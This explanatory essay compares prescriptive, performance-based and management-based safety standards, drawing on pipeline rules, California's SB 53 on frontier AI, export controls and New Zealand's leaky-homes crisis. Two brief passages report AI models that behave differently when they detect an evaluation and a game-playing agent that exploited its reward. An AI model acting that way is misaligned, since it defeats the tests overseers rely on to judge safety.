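# Performance-Based and Prescriptive Safety Standards under Technological Change, from Building Codes to AI

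## What prescriptive, performance-based and management-based standards are

A safety standard is a rule for keeping a hazardous product or activity from harming people. Governments and industry bodies write them, and some companies write their own. A *prescriptive standard* requires a particular design, material or action. A *performance standard* requires a specified, checkable result and leaves the method open. A *management-based standard* requires an organisation to find its own risks, plan for them and review the plan, without specifying the method or the result. Many legal systems also impose a *general duty* to avoid the harm itself. Authorities enforce this duty mostly after something goes wrong.

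Regulators of pipelines, aircraft, reactors and buildings have long had to choose among these types of standards. The choice now matters for artificial intelligence too, because AI changes faster than legislatures amend laws, so a rule that fits this year's systems may not fit next year's.

### One hazard, four rules

Gas transmission lines run at high pressure and rupture if the pipe wall fails. The US federal rules for these lines, as they stood in July 2026 (eCFR, *Transportation of Natural and Other Gas by Pipeline*), address this danger in several ways.

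Under one rule, an operator that wants to run a pipeline under an alternative, higher pressure limit must use micro-alloyed, fine-grained, continuously cast steel with calcium treatment. The steel's carbon equivalent may not exceed 0.25 percent by one named formula or 0.43 percent by another. The requirement for ordinary pipelines is looser. New steel pipe generally qualifies if its maker followed a listed specification, according to the text of the rule at FindLaw.

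A different rule concerns what the finished pipe can withstand, whatever the composition of its steel. Before a highly stressed steel line goes into service, the operator must hold it at a set test pressure for at least eight hours. In thinly populated areas, if a building for human occupancy stands within 300 feet of the line, that pressure must be at least 125 percent of the maximum operating pressure.

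Under the integrity-management programme, the operator has to identify the places where a rupture would do the most damage, list the threats to each stretch of pipe there, assess the risks, inspect the pipe, repair any defects it finds, and keep re-evaluating. The rule specifies the elements of the programme in detail but sets no maximum overall level of risk.

For an example of a general duty, one has to look to a neighbouring law, Section 112(r)(1) of the Clean Air Act. It binds the owners of fixed sites that handle extremely hazardous substances, so it is an analogue for pipelines and not a pipeline rule. EPA's *The General Duty Clause Fact Sheet* (2020) quotes its core requirement that owners design and maintain a safe facility, "taking such steps as are necessary to prevent releases". The owner must work out which steps are necessary.

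Real rules mix these designs. The section that prescribes the steel recipe also sets a performance requirement that a running fracture have at least a 99 percent probability of stopping within eight pipe lengths. If the steel cannot be made tough enough to meet this requirement, the operator must add crack arrestors or use heavier pipe.

### Means and ends, micro and macro

The pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to examine how regulators should choose among such designs. The answer was the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), which also drew on case studies of pipelines and offshore platforms. Its framework, in the chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, rests on two distinctions. A command can require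 a *means* (an action or a technology) or an *end* (an outcome). And it can be *micro*, aimed at one contributor to the harm, or *macro*, aimed at the harm as a whole. The committee then placed the common labels, loosely, in the resulting four cells:

| | Micro: one contributor to the harm | Macro: the harm as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** | Prescriptive, design, specification, technology-based | Management-based, system, goal-based, safety case, enforced self-regulation; also "performance-based" |
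| **Ends** | Performance-based, output-based, market-based | General duty, liability, outcome-based |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The steel recipe is micro-means, the pressure test is micro-ends, the integrity programme is macro-means, and the duty to prevent releases is macro-ends.

The committee uses car regulations to explain the micro/macro distinction, the less familiar of the two. Federal safety standards for lighting, braking and stability are micro because each deals with one factor in crashes. The fuel-economy rule is macro and ends-based because it sets an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and leaves weight, engine size and aerodynamics to the manufacturer. That average is still easy to measure. Disasters that happen once in decades cannot be measured by a yearly average, so in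 high-hazard industries a macro-ends command usually becomes a duty with penalties imposed after a disaster.

"Performance-based" appears twice in the table, and its two uses have caused much confusion. Traditionally the term meant a rule that specifies an outcome and leaves the means free. Many regulators also apply it to management-based rules, which leave firms free to choose valves and inspection tools. But a management-based rule specifies no outcome. It tells managers to analyse, plan, document, audit and revise. The committee points out that such a rule is "prescriptive" in the ordinary sense, since a firm may not substitute another activity for the required planning. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who sat on the committee, and Thomas Menzies, who directed the study, call the "performance-based" label a mistake in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, an essay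 in The Regulatory Review that shares the report's title. They add that even if a rule required a firm to reduce the risk of very rare accidents, the firm could hardly demonstrate that it had done so.

Management-based rules are probably called "performance-based" partly because "prescriptive" has come to sound like criticism and "performance-based" like praise. The label has spread well beyond these rules. On its page *General Duty Clause under the Clean Air Act Section 112(r)(1)*, EPA describes even the general duty as a "performance based authority". This loose usage is misleading because anyone who hears that a rule is performance-based will assume that somebody has measured a result, while under a management-based rule an inspector may have seen only a plan.

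Performance standards do not always give firms more freedom. Coglianese (2019), presenting the report to PHMSA's advisory committees, quoted its point that an ends-based rule is no more flexible than a means-based one if firms can currently reach the required end in only one way. A performance standard and a prescriptive standard may therefore require the same thing of every firm when enacted. If someone later invents a second way to reach that end, the performance standard allows firms to use it, while the prescriptive standard still requires the first.

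### How a standard goes stale

*Durability* is the degree to which a standard still covers the hazard, can still be followed and still reduces the harm after the technology changes, without being amended. A standard can fail in any of these three ways.

A rule's *trigger*, the condition that decides whether it applies to a given product, model or firm, may stop identifying the hazard. The eight-hour pressure test applies to steel pipelines above a certain stress, and plastic pipe has its own test. A high-pressure pipeline made of a new composite material would fall outside the wording of both sections, even though it could also burst.

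A required method may also become unsuitable, or inferior to something newer. Federal pipeline rules, for example, let operators install various metal components only if the manufacturer had followed a listed edition of an industry standard. A notice in the regulator's archive, PHMSA (1983), concerned components made to unlisted editions. Operators could not use those components, whatever their quality, until the government amended the rule.

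The third failure is that the test stops tracking the harm, which is harder to notice because the rule still applies and firms still comply. Every test relies on a *proxy*, a measurable feature that stands in for what the rule is meant to control, and the link between the two can break. The pipeline rules guard against this by specifying when an old test result no longer counts. An operator may treat a manufacturing defect as stable if the pipe has passed a test at 1.25 times its maximum allowable operating pressure and has had no reportable incident from such a defect since. But if that maximum later rises, or if the stresses that fatigue the metal increase, the operator must treat the segment as high-risk again. With AI, the conditions under which a test result loses its meaning are less well understood. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*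 (2026), the press release for that report, notes that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently in the two. A pass from such a model may show little beyond how it behaves when tested.

The features that keep a standard applicable as technology changes can also make it harder to check whether a firm complies. A general duty rarely becomes outdated because it names no method or test, although the Clean Air Act's version applies only at fixed sites. But there is not much to check before an accident. The National Academies committee adds that firms may underestimate their liability, that bankruptcy limits what they can be made to pay, and that penalties after the fact may be unacceptable as the only control where the harm is catastrophic. An inspector can verify the steel recipe from mill records, but a better alloy can make it obsolete. Management-based rules can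 last because the firm rewrites its own plan as things change, but the regulator needs staff with the expertise to tell a good plan from a poor one. This may be why regulators seldom rely on management-based rules alone. The National Academies found that these rules tend to work in combination with micro-level rules.

### The AI vocabulary

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, which consist of layers of connected simple computing units. Each connection has an adjustable number called a *weight*. Developers train a model by feeding it data and adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

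A *frontier model*, loosely, is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, but a law needs a more precise definition. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 and available as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), first defines a "foundation model" as one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This threshold triggers the law's requirements and serves as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, which are what worry legislators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to triggers based on characteristics of the model because the frontier keeps moving. California's legislators anticipated this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology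 must recommend whether to update the definition, but it cannot make the change itself.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The leading developers first adopted such policies voluntarily, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to make those commitments enforceable. Frameworks commonly contain *capability thresholds*, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The *deployment surface* is the setting in which people or programs use a model, such as a chat product, a programming interface, an autonomous agent or the developer's own research.

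### The same four rules for a biological weapon

SB 53 counts a model's expert-level help in making a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk if that help could foreseeably and materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

A prescriptive standard might require developers to remove papers on making viruses more transmissible from their training data, or to install a specified filter on the model's answers. An inspector could check either measure, but it is doubtful that either would work for long. Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Leashes, not guardrails* that banning racial variables does not stop a model from discriminating if it can learn to do so from postcodes. Similarly, a model trained without the forbidden papers might piece the knowledge together from permitted ones. According to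 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage.

A performance standard would set a result, for instance that novices using the model must do no better at planning the weapon than novices using an ordinary search engine. The comparison fits SB 53's definition, which excludes information already public in much the same form. It also requires a test that measures real help without teaching the skill.

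SB 53 is mainly management-based. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines its capability thresholds, what mitigations it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The statute lets the company set the thresholds.

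A general duty would require developers to take due care that their models do not help anyone build such a weapon. The phrase "due care" appears in SB 53 only in the legislature's opening findings, where it creates no obligation.

Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules for AI as a whole. They argue that AI systems differ too much in construction and use, and change too quickly, for one design rule or one test to fit them all. They call fixed design rules and uniform tests "guardrails", which suit a road whose course is known in advance, and management-based rules "leashes", which allow movement but need someone to hold them. They make an exception for narrow uses such as an AI-assisted car brake, which can reasonably face the same test as any other brake. Their argument is good on how to cover such varied systems but weaker on how regulators would check what firms do. The National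 Academies' worry that regulators may lack the expertise to judge a firm's plans applies to AI at least as much as to pipelines.

### What can change

Three sorts of change in AI recur in what follows.

A network's *architecture* is how its units connect, in what order, and with what functions between them. A developer changes the architecture when it switches from a network that runs in full on every word to one that sends each word through only a few of its many parts. A rule that required developers to monitor a particular component would not apply to a new design that lacked it.

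The *training method* is how the weights get their values. For years developers made models more capable chiefly by enlarging pretraining, the long first run on huge amounts of data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that nearly every major AI regulation, in force or in draft, relied heavily on this trend continuing. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining. For example, a developer might train a pretrained text model further on mathematics problems, rewarding answers that a checking program marks correct. SB 53 counts the operations used in this further training, but not the computation a finished model uses to work longer on a question, because that isn't training.

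The *deployment surface* can change without any change to the model. Weights that answered questions in a chat window can later drive an agent that searches the literature, runs code and places orders with a laboratory supplier. A test of whether the model refuses dangerous questions in chat was not designed to cover those orders. A developer may also start using the model in its own research. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company does not trigger the duty to publish a transparency report. Internal use is covered by separate duties. A large developer's framework must also address the risks from internal use, and the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

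## Theories of why safety standards go out of date

Regulators have long had to deal with technologies that change after the rules are written, and changes in AI architecture, training and deployment are recent examples. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) defines the "pacing problem" as the notion that innovation increasingly outruns the ability of laws and regulations to keep up. Regulators are usually advised to state a goal and let firms choose the method. This became presidential policy in the United States in 1993, when Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 directed federal agencies to specify performance objectives where feasible.

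### The case for setting goals

Regulators know less than firms do about any one factory or railway, and conditions differ from firm to firm. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, point out that a regulator who picks one device for a whole industry will raise costs for some firms. If the regulator sets only the result, each firm can look for its own cheapest way to reach it.

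Prescriptive standards can also discourage invention, because a firm that must wait for an amendment before it can use a better device has little reason to develop one. A performance standard lets the firm profit from the device at once. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003) add that performance standards can accommodate new hazards as well as new technology. Their paper, *Performance-Based Regulation*, summarizes a workshop of academics and officials from a dozen agencies.

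The last step in the argument is that a standard that sets a goal lasts longer because goals change more slowly than techniques. An American court remarked in 1988 that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring cars to have lights. Montgomery and colleagues reply that an infrared system may one day be cheaper than headlights. Requiring drivers to see would then still make sense, but requiring lights would impose a needless cost.

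Nobody can enforce "drivers must be able to see in the dark" on its own. Montgomery and colleagues, following Hemenway, divide a performance standard into three parts: a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers, and a test. Suppose the criterion is that the driver can make out a pedestrian 100 metres away, and the test measures the light falling on the road. A car with an infrared display would meet the requirement and the criterion but fail the test. The argument that goals outlast techniques is therefore strongest for the requirement and weakest for the test, which is itself a technique and is the part that inspectors use.

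### An economic model of the choice

Economists have mostly favoured performance standards. In *Performance, Process, and Design Standards in Environmental Regulation*, Hueth and Melkonyan (2003) observe that the literature treats design standards as inefficient in virtually every setting. Yet rules for food safety, hazardous waste and nuclear power combine performance and design standards. Hueth and Melkonyan built a model to test whether regulators have good reason to do this.

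In the model, a firm can choose among *n* technologies for controlling pollution, and pollution is either high or low. If the firm uses technology *i* and spends *a* dollars on running it carefully, the probability of high pollution is πᵢ(*a*). More care lowers this probability but never brings it to zero. High pollution costs society *D* but costs the firm only *d*. The firm's total wealth, *W*, is more than *d* but less than *D*.

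The regulator cannot tell which technology is the safest, but it knows that one of them, technology 0, is better than a random pick. It also cannot see how much care the firm takes unless it pays for monitoring. One of the technologies gives the firm a private benefit *b*, and that technology may not be the safest.

A design standard imposes technology 0. The expected benefit to society is then

*b*/*n* − π₀(*a*₀(*d*))·*D* − *a*₀(*d*),

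where *a*₀(*d*) is the amount of care the firm takes when it has only its own loss, *d*, to worry about. The regulator has settled the technology, perhaps not the best one, and has left the firm with too little reason to run it carefully.

Under a performance standard, the regulator pays to measure pollution and fines the firm when pollution is high. If the fine is large enough, the firm faces the full social cost, so it picks the safest technology and takes the right amount of care, even if the regulator doesn't know which technology that is. This precise version of the information argument depends on measurement being cheap and on the firm being able to pay the fine.

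Fines can fail to prevent large disasters because a firm cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose an accident would cost society $10 billion, the firm is worth $1 billion, and a $5 million precaution would cut the chance of the accident by a tenth of a percentage point. The precaution would save society $10 million in expectation but save the firm at most $1 million, so the firm will not buy it. Hueth and Melkonyan find that in such cases the regulator may do better to combine the fine with a process standard, under which it monitors the firm's care directly. A design standard is the efficient choice when results are expensive to measure and the firm knows little more than the regulator about which technology is best.

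This model assumes that technology does not change, but one can work out roughly how change would affect the choice of standard. New methods unknown to the regulator make technology 0 worse relative to the best available technology, which favours a performance standard. They may also make results more expensive to measure if the old instruments do not suit the new methods, which favours the alternatives. The innovation argument includes only the first effect.

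Other economic work also considers what the regulator can observe. The USDA Economic Research Service contrasts emissions from a fixed source such as a factory, which are easy to measure, with runoff from farms, which can be impossible to observe. Montero (2005), in *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions*, compared tradable permits with uniform standards where the regulator sees each firm's pollution-control equipment but not its emissions or output. In some cases the standards, though less flexible, produced lower emissions than the permits. Even when performance is easy to measure, a performance standard may not be the best choice. According to Marino (1995), in *Are safety and environmental performance standards optimal regulatory instruments?*, such standards are generally not optimal when a firm's product market is imperfect and its production costs depend on its spending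 on safety.

### How much of the case rests on evidence

Several participants in the workshop suggested that performance standards are probably preferable in the great majority of situations, but they and others acknowledged that there was little evidence for this. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead asked the participants for systematic studies comparing performance standards with design standards, searched the academic literature, and asked an international mailing list, but found none. Fourteen years later, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) still described the reasons for preferring performance standards as "largely theoretical and conjectural".

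Coglianese blames this partly on the lack of a clear classification. Performance standards differ among themselves along six dimensions, and a result that holds for one may not hold for another. Most of the examples here come from the 2003 article:

- The specificity of the required outcome. A rule might forbid trackside plants to become a fire hazard, or require them to stay three feet from the track.
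- The distance between that outcome and the regulator's real goal. Preventing injuries in air crashes is the goal itself, whereas engine power sufficient to reach cruising altitude quickly is only one contributor to it.
- The way the regulator determines performance. A monitor in a smokestack measures it, and a computer simulation of a nuclear plant predicts it.
- The basis for the required level, which may be a judgement about acceptable risk or simply what known technology can achieve.
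- The characteristics of the regulated firms. Small ones may prefer to hear exactly what to do.
- The burden of proof: either the firm must show that it complies or the regulator must show that it does not.

A standard that loosely describes an outcome close to the real goal should survive much technical change, but it is harder to check. An inspector can check the three-foot rule with a tape measure, but must use judgement to decide what counts as a "fire hazard". If a regulator sets a required level based on what existing technology can achieve, that level will become too lax as the technology improves, even though every word of the rule still applies.

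Reactor accidents are too rare to measure, so firms submit models that predict the risk. One workshop participant feared "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its model and data so that its preferred design looks safe. If the regulator responds by specifying how firms must build their models, firms lose much of their flexibility. Something similar happened with nitrogen oxide emissions, even though instruments can measure them. In a passage that Montgomery and colleagues quote, Coglianese describes how the Environmental Protection Agency let engine makers choose how to cut these emissions, then added "layer upon layer of requirements" about testing. The engine makers now employ teams of engineers to comply with those requirements.

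*On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese's summary of the argument in The Regulatory Review, lists four dangers. Firms may cheat, as Volkswagen did on emissions. They may satisfy the test at the expense of its purpose. Regulators may focus on one value and neglect another, as happened with early rules on air bags and child-resistant caps. Finally, flexible rules do not end litigation. Coglianese concludes that performance standards require someone to be able to define, measure and monitor the performance in question, which many hazards do not allow.

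A fair reply at the workshop was that a prescriptive standard can be a "fig leaf" over the same ignorance. Compliance with a prescriptive rule is easy to check, but the rule's effect on safety may not be. For example, an inspector can confirm that a required valve is there, but perhaps nobody knows how much safety it provides.

### Technology-neutral law

Lawyers have argued over much the same question under the name of *technology neutrality*, which roughly means drafting laws without reference to particular technologies. Many areas of law are neutral without any special effort. Bennett Moses, in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, notes that most inventions require no change in the law, since killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Courts can also interpret old words broadly. Leenes recounts how the Dutch Supreme Court applied a property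 provision to electricity by considering the provision's purpose, which was to protect an owner's assets. Electricity is like other assets in that it has value and people can control and transfer it.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) turns this into a general programme. It argues that lawmakers respond to each breakthrough with specially written, brittle statutes that entrench incumbents, when the general tools of the common law would be enough. The argument is persuasive about durability, but as a policy for catastrophic hazards it has the weakness of every general duty, since courts mostly act after the harm.

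When legislators do write new rules, the advice to make them technology-neutral is ambiguous. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, observes that its advocates use the term in several different senses. Kamecke and Koerber (2008), writing about market regulation, use it to mean that the market rather than the state should decide which technologies succeed. In American copyright law, it means treating old and new technologies equally. Craig, in *Technological neutrality*, objects that extending old rights into new settings is not truly neutral, and argues that legislators and courts must recalibrate the rights as circumstances change.

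These senses can give opposite answers. Aereo, a company that sent free-to-air television to its customers over the internet, used an array of tiny antennas, one for each subscriber, and made a separate copy of a programme for each. In *Aereo, Copyright, Technological neutrality, function v. effect*, Sag asks whether neutrality concerns what a technology does or the effect it has. Aereo resembled many people using their own aerials and recorders in its function, but a company transmitting television to the public in its effect.

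Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, describes a trade-off between sustainability and legal certainty. The less a law is tied to present technology, the longer it may last, but the less sure anyone can be about what it requires today. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) makes the same point about firms. A small company may not know which equipment will produce a required output, whereas anyone can understand an order to install a component. Some regulations therefore give examples of technologies that qualify. Koops suggests combining abstract and concrete rules, putting them at different levels of legislation and evaluating them periodically. A legislature can then set the goal in a statute and leave the detail to rules that an agency can amend more easily.

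Another objection is that technology-neutral wording may only hide assumptions about the technology of its day. Congress wrote the US Copyright Act in neutral terms to avoid having to revise it too often. Greenberg (2016) challenged that premise in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*. A reply, *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, accepts much of the analysis but blames some of the errors on judges who departed from the neutral approach. Paul Ohm argued against neutral drafting for surveillance law in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). Assumptions can also persist through reform. Kerr (2013), in *The Next Generation Privacy Act*, reported that the 1986 statute on government access to internet communications was widely regarded as outdated, but that the proposals to reform it kept its original structure.

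*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes two copyright statutes, one worded too narrowly and the other too broadly. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 imposed royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music, because Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes. Its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything on a computer's hard drive. An appeals court therefore held that the Act did not cover an early MP3 player that copied files from a computer, and acknowledged that this would gut the law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned the distribution of any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" designed mainly to decrypt copyrighted works. One of its architects had physical "black boxes" in mind, but these never appeared. Pirates used free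 software instead, and courts applied the ban to programs and even to hyperlinks, which raised unexpected questions about free speech.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts both as failures. The second judgment is debatable, because the broad wording did cover the software that performed the same function as the black boxes. Neutral wording does seem to keep applying for longer, but it may apply to things that the people who voted for it did not expect.

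### Governance misspecification

The article's general explanation is that legislators often cannot write their purpose into a rule that people can follow and enforce, so they use a proxy. "Governance misspecification" occurs when the proxy fails to serve the purpose, either because legislators drafted it carelessly or because the technology has changed.

The term comes from AI safety research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points as a proxy for winning, expecting it to collect them by racing. The program instead learned to score more by circling and hitting the same bonus items repeatedly, without finishing the course.

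A legal proxy can be *overinclusive*, covering things it should not, or *underinclusive*, missing things it should cover. Some error of both kinds is normal and worth accepting, but it becomes a problem when it grows. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour penalises some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an instruction to drive safely.

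American export controls on supercomputers show how a standard can go out of date. The government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1991 set the limit at 195. Ordinary commercial machines, including foreign ones, soon exceeded that limit, so the rule began to restrict sales that had no military importance. The government raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999. It raised the limit three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000, more than 400 times the original figure.

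These amendments corrected the number but could not address a different change in the late 1990s, when engineers learned to link many ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Anyone with enough computers not subject to the controls could now exceed any limit. The controls nevertheless stayed in force until 2006, when the government adopted a new measure.

The MTOPS rule named no chip, manufacturer or design, so it appeared technology-neutral. Yet it depended on an assumption about the technology of 1991, that great computing power comes in a single machine. This is good evidence for the critics of neutral drafting. It also shows that updating the threshold is an adequate remedy only while the measured quantity still tracks the danger. The article extends this concern to AI rules based on training compute.

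The article proposes several remedies. A legislature can avoid using a proxy, as the Sherman Act of 1890 did by directly outlawing agreements in restraint of trade, though this makes the rule somewhat harder to enforce. It can state the rule's purpose in the text to help courts interpret the proxy. It can order periodic reviews, though agencies often treat these as a formality. It can also let agencies amend rules faster, since a US agency must normally publish a proposed rule, take comments, and wait 30 days after final publication before the rule takes effect.

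The Commerce Department can shorten the procedure. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia responded with modified versions that the rule didn't cover. The department announced a rule covering these too in October 2023. It waived the usual waiting period and brought the change into force in less than a week, but this was still about a year after the first rule.

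### Durability against checkability

A simple calculation shows how the time to amend a rule interacts with the ease of checking it. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

Imagine that a rule works until some technical change breaks it, and then does nothing until the regulator repairs it. Over a long period,

share of time valid = mean life ÷ (mean life + time to amend).

If a specific rule goes out of date after two years on average, a flexible one after eight, and each takes three years to amend, the specific rule is valid 40 percent of the time (2/5) and the flexible rule 73 percent (8/11). If inspectors catch 90 percent of violations of the specific rule while it is valid, and 40 percent for the flexible rule, then over the whole period they catch 36 percent of violations under the specific rule (2/5 × 90 percent) and 29 percent under the flexible one (8/11 × 40 percent).

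| Rule | Mean life | Time to amend | Share of time valid | Caught while valid | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 2 years | 3 years | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Flexible | 8 years | 3 years | 73% | 40% | 29% |
| Specific, amended faster | 2 years | 6 months | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Flexible, amended faster | 8 years | 6 months | 94% | 40% | 38% |

With these numbers, the flexible rule lasts longer but protects less. Faster amendment doubles the specific rule's score but adds only nine points to that of the flexible rule, whose main weakness is that inspectors miss most violations. If amendments still took the original three years, the flexible rule would need a detection rate of about 50 percent to match the specific one. If amendments to both rules took longer than about 5.7 years, the flexible rule would protect more even at 40 percent. Flexible wording is therefore most useful when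 a legislature rarely amends its laws, and better inspection when a regulator's rules already last.

The calculation leaves out the effects of a stale rule, which may still give some protection or, if it blocks a safer method, may do harm. The formula also assumes that each amendment repairs the rule, but the later increases in the MTOPS limit did not. The time to amend is counted from when the rule stops working, so it includes the time people take to notice. That may be long when a proxy fails, because firms still pass the test and inspectors still record the passes.

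## Building codes and new construction materials

Buildings stand for decades, but the products used in them can change within a few years. New Zealand and England both replaced detailed building rules with general goals, and builders in both countries then put defective or dangerous claddings on thousands of homes. American codes kept strict height limits on timber buildings, and developers waited years for general permission to build tall buildings from a new kind of timber.

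### How a performance-based code works

Clause E2 of New Zealand's building code, which covers external moisture, has several levels. Its *objective* is to protect people from illness or injury caused by water entering a building. Its *functional requirement* is that buildings adequately resist moisture from outside. A more specific *performance* provision requires roofs and exterior walls to keep out water "that could cause undue dampness, or damage to building elements" and, like the objective and the functional requirement, doesn't mention any material.

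Such wording is too general for a builder to work from, so the government also publishes *acceptable solutions*, or deemed-to-satisfy solutions, methods that automatically count as complying. An acceptable solution is in effect an optional prescriptive standard. The government may also publish a *verification method*, a test or calculation that a builder can use to show that another design complies. A builder who departs from the acceptable solution is proposing an *alternative solution*, and must convince whoever issues the building consent that it meets the performance provision. The EU's AI Act has a similar structure for general-purpose AI models, whose developers may follow an official code of practice or show in another way that they comply.

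A performance-based code's goals don't have to be amended when a new material arrives, because the code already allows alternative ways to meet them. But someone must predict how a product with no track record will behave over the life of a building. In New Zealand, a council inspector or private certifier had to make that prediction and be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the design would comply.

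### New Zealand's leaking homes

New Zealand adopted this structure in the Building Act 1991, and the new code took effect in January 1993. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* traces the reform to builders' complaints about heavy-handed regulation in the late 1970s. Parliament wanted more innovation and lower costs. It also ended the councils' monopoly on inspection. Owners could hire a private certifier, whose certificate the council had to accept (May 2004, *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*). The Act did not require anyone to inspect a building during construction.

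From the mid-1990s a "Mediterranean" style became popular, with flush plaster walls, balconies and no eaves. Builders covered timber frames with *monolithic cladding*, a seamless-looking layer of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene, often without a drainage cavity behind it. From 1995 the timber was often untreated. Rain driven into the joints could not get out, so the frames rotted.

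In February 2002 the Building Industry Authority, the small state agency that oversaw the code, appointed three people, led by the former State Services Commissioner Don Hunn, to investigate. The *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) describes frames that had rotted substantially within two years of construction. Older houses had leaked too, but their designs let water escape, sometimes by accident. The new walls relied on perfect seals, and many builders did not understand why joints needed *flashings*, the strips that divert water from them.

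The inspectors had little guidance for judging these walls. The acceptable solution did not cover many modern claddings. The verification method had nine lines on domestic windows, doors and claddings, which mostly cited a joint Australian and New Zealand test standard. Hunn and colleagues concluded that approval of alternative solutions had become "too easy" for cladding, although designers often complained that officials were slow to approve such solutions.

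Officials who could not assess a cladding themselves relied on written appraisals, chiefly from the Building Research Association of New Zealand (BRANZ). BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems, but the investigators knew of no specific tests of whether water got through the walls. The appraisals they read did not list the test standard. Critics told the investigators that appraisals relied heavily on manufacturers' literature and often considered a product by itself rather than as part of a wall.

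The Act had provided a stricter route. A manufacturer could ask the Building Industry Authority to accredit a product, and officials had to accept any product it accredited. The Authority had granted only 11 accreditations, none for cladding. It received several applications for claddings but found the evidence inadequate, and the applicants gave up. They didn't need accreditation, because inspectors accepted an appraisal anyway.

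The best evidence that weak verification mattered comes from the same code's clause on structural strength. That clause was also performance-based, but it came with highly prescriptive acceptable solutions and detailed criteria for checking alternatives. Interviewees told the investigators that inspectors therefore concentrated on structure and shied away from the vague clauses on moisture and durability. Structure may be easier to specify, which weakens the comparison, but both clauses operated under the same Act, with the same inspectors and builders.

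The role of private certifiers is harder to judge. Hunn and colleagues heard little to distinguish them from council inspectors, and did not consider inspection a fundamental cause of the leaks. May was more critical, describing poorly trained certifiers and a "race to the bottom" in which developers could choose a lenient council or certifier. These accounts are compatible, because councils and certifiers might both have cut their inspections if they competed for the same fees. Some told the investigators that market fees would not pay for more inspection.

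### How many homes, and at what cost

Leaks inside walls are hard to count. In 2002 Hunn and colleagues estimated that repairs to apartments built over the previous decade would cost NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million. May cites reports of up to 18,000 affected homes. According to Layton, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers gave a consensus forecast in 2009 of 42,000 failures among homes built between 1992 and 2008, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000. The firm estimated the cost at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars.

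An expert panel had argued for the top of that range and a cost of almost NZ$23 billion, according to Building Today's *Weathertightness*, but officials thought this was too high. The highest figure, NZ$47 billion, is the author Peter Dyer's own estimate. He told 1News, in *Rottenomics author says leaky buildings saga has cost New Zealand $47 billion* (2019), that an unreleased 2014 government report had estimated about 174,000 leaky homes, but that report gave no cost. These figures cover different sets of buildings, so they do not show a steady growth in damage. But even the cautious 2009 forecast of the number of leaky homes was more than twice the early estimate.

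### What the inquiries blamed

Hunn's group found almost universal support for the freedom the new code allowed, and did not propose going back to detailed prescription. A parliamentary committee reached the same view in 2003, Francesca Mold reported in the New Zealand Herald. But both inquiries wanted more prescription beneath the code's goals. Hunn's group recommended more prescriptive acceptable solutions and verification methods. The committee, according to the Herald, thought the lack of a "backstop of prescriptive 'how-to' standards" had contributed to the failure.

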